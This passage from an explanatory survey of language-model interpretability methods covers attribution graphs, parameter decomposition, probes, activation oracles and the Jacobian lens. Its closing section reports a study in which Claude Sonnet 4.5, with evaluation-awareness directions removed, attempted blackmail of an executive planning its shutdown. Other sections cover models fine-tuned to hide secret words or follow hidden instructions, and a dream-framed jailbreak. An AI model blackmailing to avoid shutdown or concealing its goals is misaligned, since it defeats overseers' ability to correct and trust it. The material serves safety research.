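A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, this typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20%. The researchers then group latents with similar roles by hand.

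In the Dallas graph, one path leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then, together with "capital", to "say Austin". Another path leads more directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin". This suggests that the model both works out the state and uses a shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing the original model. They suppressed each group by clamping its latents to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" latents and activated "California" latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

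The swap is stronger evidence than a lost ability would be, because general damage to the model is unlikely to produce the capital of the chosen state. However, the editing procedure blocks knock-on effects within the edited layers, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the latents' responses. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

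### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of edits in general. The influence of one latent on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first on the second. They then made the same edits in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. The changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the two models diverged considerably over more layers, so the graphs predict nearby effects better than distant ones.

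The most serious omission is attention, because the method takes the attention patterns as given. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked a multiple-choice question about what year World War II ended, it answered "B", the option for 1945. The graph traced the answer to latents active on option B, but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The model probably did this using attention. Ameisen and colleagues say this omission makes the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

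Other gaps come from the dictionary. When someone asked for malware in garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive latents by default, so they can miss that a model may answer a question partly because something has switched off its "can't answer" latents. Feature splitting also remains a problem. In a set of twelve prompts that the model completed with "during", no latent was active on all twelve.

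Letting latents write to several layers simplifies the graphs but can hide steps in the model's computation. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph built from separate transcoders for each layer had a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to latents in the first layer, hiding a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforce each other from layer to layer. If the original model contains this loop, the simpler graph describes the wrong mechanism.

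Other researchers can now check such results on open-weight models, using the library that Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

### Bringing attention into the graph

An attention score depends on two tokens, one that may receive information and one that may supply it. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the score can therefore be divided among pairs of latents, one from each token. If each token has 100 active latents, one score in one attention head would have 10,000 pairs. A computation may also be spread over several heads, so examining one head at a time could be misleading.

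Kamath and colleagues later extended attribution graphs to attention layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this work did not find a way to divide attention into units that span several heads. They try to find such units by decomposing the model's weights.

### Parameter decomposition

The weights carry out the computation, so decomposing them may get closer to the model's mechanisms than decomposing its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of this method, attribution-based parameter decomposition. It writes all of a network's weights as a sum of components, which are trained to be faithful (they add up to the original weights), minimal (the network needs only a few of them on any one input) and simple (each uses as little machinery as possible). The method uses attributions to estimate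 which components matter on an input.

This version is expensive because every component is as large as the whole network. Stochastic parameter decomposition, a later method by some of the same researchers, instead divides each weight matrix W into small pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. If the activation has no component along v, removing the subcomponent doesn't change the output.

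A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is on each token, as a number g between 0 (removable) and 1 (necessary). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, runs the model with these altered weights, and minimises a loss whose main terms are

KL(y, y′) + λ Σ gᵖ

where y is the original prediction, y′ is the prediction with the altered weights, and p is a positive constant. The first term requires the output to survive the random removals, and the second keeps the number of necessary subcomponents low.

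The random removals discourage splitting. Suppose ten subcomponents have nearly the same directions, and each can do the whole job alone. Marking one as necessary on each input and the other nine as removable would look very sparse, and the output would be right if all nine were removed together. But the random removals leave the nine at half strength on average, so the combined output would be about 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the correct size.

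These methods can recover the known mechanisms of toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition and mechanisms that span several layers. Earlier work also used parameter decomposition to find induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, in a small transformer trained for that task. That work decomposed only one layer of GPT-2 small.

Bushnaq and colleagues later decomposed a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, except for its embeddings, which contain more than half of those parameters. They replaced some of the random removals with adversarial ones, chosen to do as much damage as possible. The decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents in use, and an average of 205 of them were necessary on each token.

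The model's loss was 2.72 nats with every subcomponent switched on, compared with 2.71 for the original. The loss rose to 2.94 with only the necessary subcomponents on, about the level the original had reached after 12% of its training. Gao and colleagues' SAE degraded GPT-4's performance by a similar amount when applied to a single layer, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

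Removing subcomponents that the method classifies as unnecessary can still damage the model's predictions. When an adversary had 20 optimisation steps to choose which of them to weaken or remove, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps, it was 40.2, and the predictions had collapsed. Ordinary use might never involve such removals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, because an adversary can exploit tiny amounts of interference, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

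The evidence on splitting is better. When the method started with between half and four times as many subcomponents, it still used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, whereas the number of latents that transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. The subcomponents also gave a lower loss than transcoders at the same sparsity when each method was trained with its usual objective, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched.

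Parameter decomposition can also be used to analyze attention. The attention score from one token to another is a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query weights and one from the key weights. In the second layer, one such pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only part of the mechanism. Ablating the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating any other query subcomponent changed average attention very little.

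Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a subcomponent. It was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output direction so that the model would write ":o" instead. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects, near the emoticons and in other text. Fine-tuning on 10 examples did less damage than the edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers say they chose a favourable case, so the experiment is weak evidence that editing weights this way avoids the side effects of editing latents.

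The method still has some of the problems of dictionaries. It can still merge mechanisms, since a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along v or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but one can't compute the output from them without the original model. How subcomponents combine inside the feed-forward nonlinearities is still largely unexplained.

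### Training models with sparse weights

Researchers can also train a model that is easier to decompose. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a transformer's weights to zero during training, so each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a comparable loss on pretraining text. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired performance.

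*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this analysis to single weights. The researchers compared weight-sparse models with dense ones, including Pythia-70M, and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models were interpretable on their own. The fraction was far lower in the dense models.

A weight-sparse model needs no separate dictionary, so there is no reconstruction error to obscure part of its computation. But because most of its connections are missing, it predicts text less well than a dense model of the same size and must be larger to match the dense model's loss.

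The sparse model is also different from the one people use, and it may do the same task in another way. The OpenAI researchers therefore trained some sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps called bridges that translate between their activations at each layer. Training requires a model that combines layers from both to predict text well. Researchers can then test in the dense model what they find in the sparse one. But the bridges are learned approximations, and activations can translate well between two models that compute them differently, so an explanation of the sparse model may still not be faithful to the dense one.

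## Methods that read activations without a fixed dictionary

A researcher can check directly whether an activation contains a particular piece of information, without first dividing the model into a long list of parts as dictionaries and weight decompositions do.

### Linear probes and difference-of-means directions

To train a linear probe, researchers collect activations and label each one, for example as coming from a harmful or a harmless prompt. The probe turns an activation x into an estimated probability that the property is present:

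p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + c)))

Training adjusts the direction w and the offset c to minimise the average loss, which is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. A difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation, since w is the average activation on examples with the property minus the average on examples without it.

The difference of means and the direction found by a trained probe can differ. Suppose a property raises two coordinates of the activation by 1 each, but the second coordinate also varies widely for unrelated reasons. The difference of means points equally along both. A trained probe gives more weight to the first coordinate because it separates the two classes more reliably. With enough data, the probe should therefore classify better, but the difference of means is closer to how the property changes the activation.

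Both methods use the whole activation, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A probe's reading is the sum of its readings on the reconstruction and on the error:

w·x = w·x̂ + w·(x − x̂)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the activation was (3.3, 4.1) and the reconstruction was (3, 4). A probe along (0.8, −0.6) gives 0.18 on the activation and 0 on the reconstruction, so the entire 0.18 comes from the reconstruction error. The DeepMind team's harmful-intent probe could lose accuracy in the same way when it used only reconstructions.

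Neither method can find a property that nobody has labelled, such as a model's belief about its user's native language. Both can also pick up incidental differences between the labelled groups, such as the question marks in the DeepMind team's harmless prompts. The model may not use the information they detect.

### Readers that answer questions

LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) trains a language model, the reader, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate. It also writes a question about the attribute and the correct answer. Researchers run the target model on the prompt, insert its activations into the reader, which is usually a copy of the target model, and fine-tune the reader to give that answer.

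In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such readers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. They added seven classification tasks, phrased as yes-or-no questions, and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after those the activations came from. This last task needs no human labels because the answers are in the text.

The question to the reader contains one placeholder token for each activation. After the reader's second layer, the method changes the reader's own activation h at each placeholder to

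h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

where v is the target model's activation. This rescaling lets the reader accept vectors from many sources, including the difference between two models' activations. It also discards the length of v, so an activation and another twice as long in the same direction look identical to the reader.

The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, although the readers had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The reader named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another, versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions, and the reader identified these 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The reader also did better than a method based on SAE latents at guessing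 which gender a model assumed its user to have.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) keep a dictionary but train it to help predict the text that follows a passage, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations. For each token, an encoder passes only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts to a decoder, which receives no other information about the activations. They train the encoder and decoder together, then fine-tune the decoder to answer questions. Because the encoder never receives the question, it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

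The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B with jailbreaks, including one that presents a dangerous request as part of a dream. The reader identified the dangerous request in 50% of these cases, compared with less than 30% for both a LatentQA reader and direct questions to Llama. On another jailbreak, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the reader's success rate, so the limit can exclude important information. An SAE was also better at finding latents directly relevant to a concept the researchers injected.

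The dictionary lets people compare the reader's answer with the active concepts. For example, when Llama refused 50 harmful requests, the reader attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the label also mentioned full stops and the concept may therefore be active on many harmless requests too.

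A second example has better support because the evidence includes an intervention as well as two readings of the same activation. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the time the reader's output described Llama as considering times and dates. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had already found that suppressing date-related neurons corrects this error.

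### When the reader is guessing

A reader is itself a language model, so it can answer correctly from its own knowledge without learning much from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA reader given activations from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, and so did Llama given only the original text. For Ministral 8B, the average was 61% with activations and 68% with the text alone.

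These questions therefore can't show whether a reader has learned anything about the target model other than its input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the reader's on most of the six sets. A reader could succeed in the same way, by recovering the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

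A better test uses facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people, and the readers scored 0% on all six attributes. They then trained a reader on a larger set of such biographies. It averaged 24% across the attributes when the target had also learned the biographies and 27% when the target had not. A reader that relied on what the target had learned should have scored much lower in the second case.

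Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained readers, using invented people who were randomly assigned real foods, sports and other attributes. Readers for three open models scored about 14% on average, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and a reader for Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 35%. The trained readers had never learned the biographies, so their higher scores are evidence that they extract some information from the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the readers often guess, because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty.

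Later work has tried to make the guesses easier to recognise. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate a reader's confidence on the secret-word task. For free-text answers, the best method was to ask the same question 20 times and measure how often the answers agree. Having the reader score each possible word works better, but requires a list of those words in advance. Agreement helps identify unstable guesses, but a reader that makes the same wrong guess every time will still look confident.

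In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training in four ways, including using text the target model had written and supplying activations from more layers. They describe the capability gains as marginal, though the readers became noticeably easier to use. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives the reader no question, so the wording of a question can't suggest an answer.

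### Explanations that must reproduce the activation

A natural language autoencoder replaces the question with a reconstruction test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to write an explanation z of an activation h, and another to recover the activation from the explanation alone. The first model learns by trial and error to maximise the reward

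r = −‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. Both models start from summaries of the text before the activation, written by Claude Opus 4.5, which is enough to explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Training raises this to between 60% and 80%. The explanation works like a dictionary with ordinary sentences in place of latents, and it too leaves part of the activation out.

An explanation can be rewarded without being true. If a text concerns a Korean dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong king still gives the second model the subject, so it can improve the reconstruction. Consistent with this, deleting false claims related to the text damaged the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though deleting true claims damaged it most. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly constant during training. Claims were more reliable when they concerned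 general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores explanations separately on how well someone could predict from them without seeing the source text and on how many of their claims the source supports. An explanation full of plausible inventions could score well on prediction but badly on support.

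These explanations can still suggest something that nobody was looking for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. These examples are much stronger evidence than the explanations alone, because they come from outside the model.

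In another case, researchers used SAE latents to check what the explanations suggested. They rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491, but Opus 4.6 still reported 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, since a latent for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem and outweighed a latent for "ends in 92" on the calculator's output.

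### Directions for words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, find directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the derivatives of the final layer's activations with respect to those at an earlier layer ℓ:

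J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The averaging is meant to keep effects that a direction has in many contexts and cancel those specific to one context. The method needs no labels or trained dictionary, but it can only identify concepts that have their own token.

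The J-space is the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions, usually at most 25. The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which a small shared store makes information available to many processes in the brain. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space seems to play a comparable role from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the output.

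The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" activates the direction for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the unstated word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction was not just representing the answer "8".

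Since the lens is built from effects on the output, we should expect its directions to change what the model says. Comparing them with difference-of-means directions is more informative than confirming that they do. For each unspoken concept, such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the concepts. This largely removes the effect of any one clue or question. They then split each direction into the part inside the J-space and the remainder.

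The part inside the J-space accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of a difference-of-means direction may therefore contribute little to the targeted behaviour, and subtracting the whole direction could cause side effects without making the edit more effective.

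Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, which never accounted for more than 10% of the activations' variance. Most SAE latents don't align with it either, and those that don't are mainly for syntax and bookkeeping. Information outside the J-space can still control behaviour. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Models could also break lines at the right width when no number appeared in the lens.

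The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to produce. Sonnet 4.5 stayed fluent, and its scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. But the strongest version of the edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, and the model became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising and writing sonnets. It did much better on GSM8K when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. An edit can therefore leave fluency and MMLU scores nearly unchanged while removing much of the model's ability to combine facts without writing out the steps. Most of the tests in the studies of SAE edits would not detect this loss.

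### What each method can find

The methods have different blind spots:

| Method | What it can discover | Labels needed | How much of the activation it uses | How to check its claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Concepts nobody specified, if they have latents | None for training | All except the reconstruction error | New texts, ablation with matched controls |
| Linear probe or difference of means | Only the labelled property | Examples with and without it | All of it, along one direction | Unfamiliar data, interventions |
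| Activation oracle | Answers to any question someone asks | Question-and-answer pairs for training | Its direction but not its length | Facts the reader can't know, repeated sampling |
| Predictive concept decoder | Answers, with the concepts behind them | Question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning | The 16 strongest concepts per token | Comparison with the active concepts, interventions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Themes nobody specified | None, but it starts from model-written summaries | Its direction, with 60% to 80% of the variance explained | The source text, training data, interventions |
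| Jacobian lens | Unspoken concepts that have a single token | None | Under 10% of the variance in the J-space | Swaps and ablations |

### Combining the methods on evaluation awareness

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a scenario is a test, shows how these methods can support one another. No single study covers every step, but several studies of Claude models cover most of them.

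Researchers can use a dictionary to find a concept, then measure it with a probe that doesn't depend on the dictionary. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier used both SAE latents and directions from contrasting prompts. The choice of prompts matters because tests and real conversations also differ in subject and format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduced this problem in a study of Opus 4.6 by rewriting tests to make them more realistic. Signs that the model was aware of being tested became less common in their natural-language explanations, as expected if the explanations track that awareness. Pairs of original and rewritten tests would also be good training data for a probe.

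Real conversations provide another check on the measurement. The explanations indicated awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and both were about designing evaluations. The explanations probably reflected the subject of the conversation rather than awareness, and a probe could make the same mistake. Readers that answer questions need a further check, because they may favour whichever option comes last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks its reader whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" and then repeats the question with the options reversed.

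To test whether the concept affects behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. They removed the lens directions for about 30 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. If the ablation had no effect and the responses were independent, the chance of all 13 falling on the ablated side would be less than 1 in 8,000. But they came from only six prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

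The last step is to look for side effects. The ablated model still refused to blackmail in 93% of responses, usually on ethical grounds, so a general collapse is unlikely. But the removed directions may help the model do more than identify tests. In Opus 4.5, "fake" also appeared in the lens when the model recognised planted search results as an attempt to manipulate it. Without the "fake" direction, Sonnet 4.5 might be worse at noticing deception in general.

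Researchers could test this by asking the ablated model to identify forged documents and fraudulent emails. They could also give it two-step questions unrelated to testing and, as a control, remove the same number of lens directions for unrelated words. If the model also failed to notice ordinary fraud, the 13 blackmail attempts would be weaker evidence about evaluation awareness in particular.
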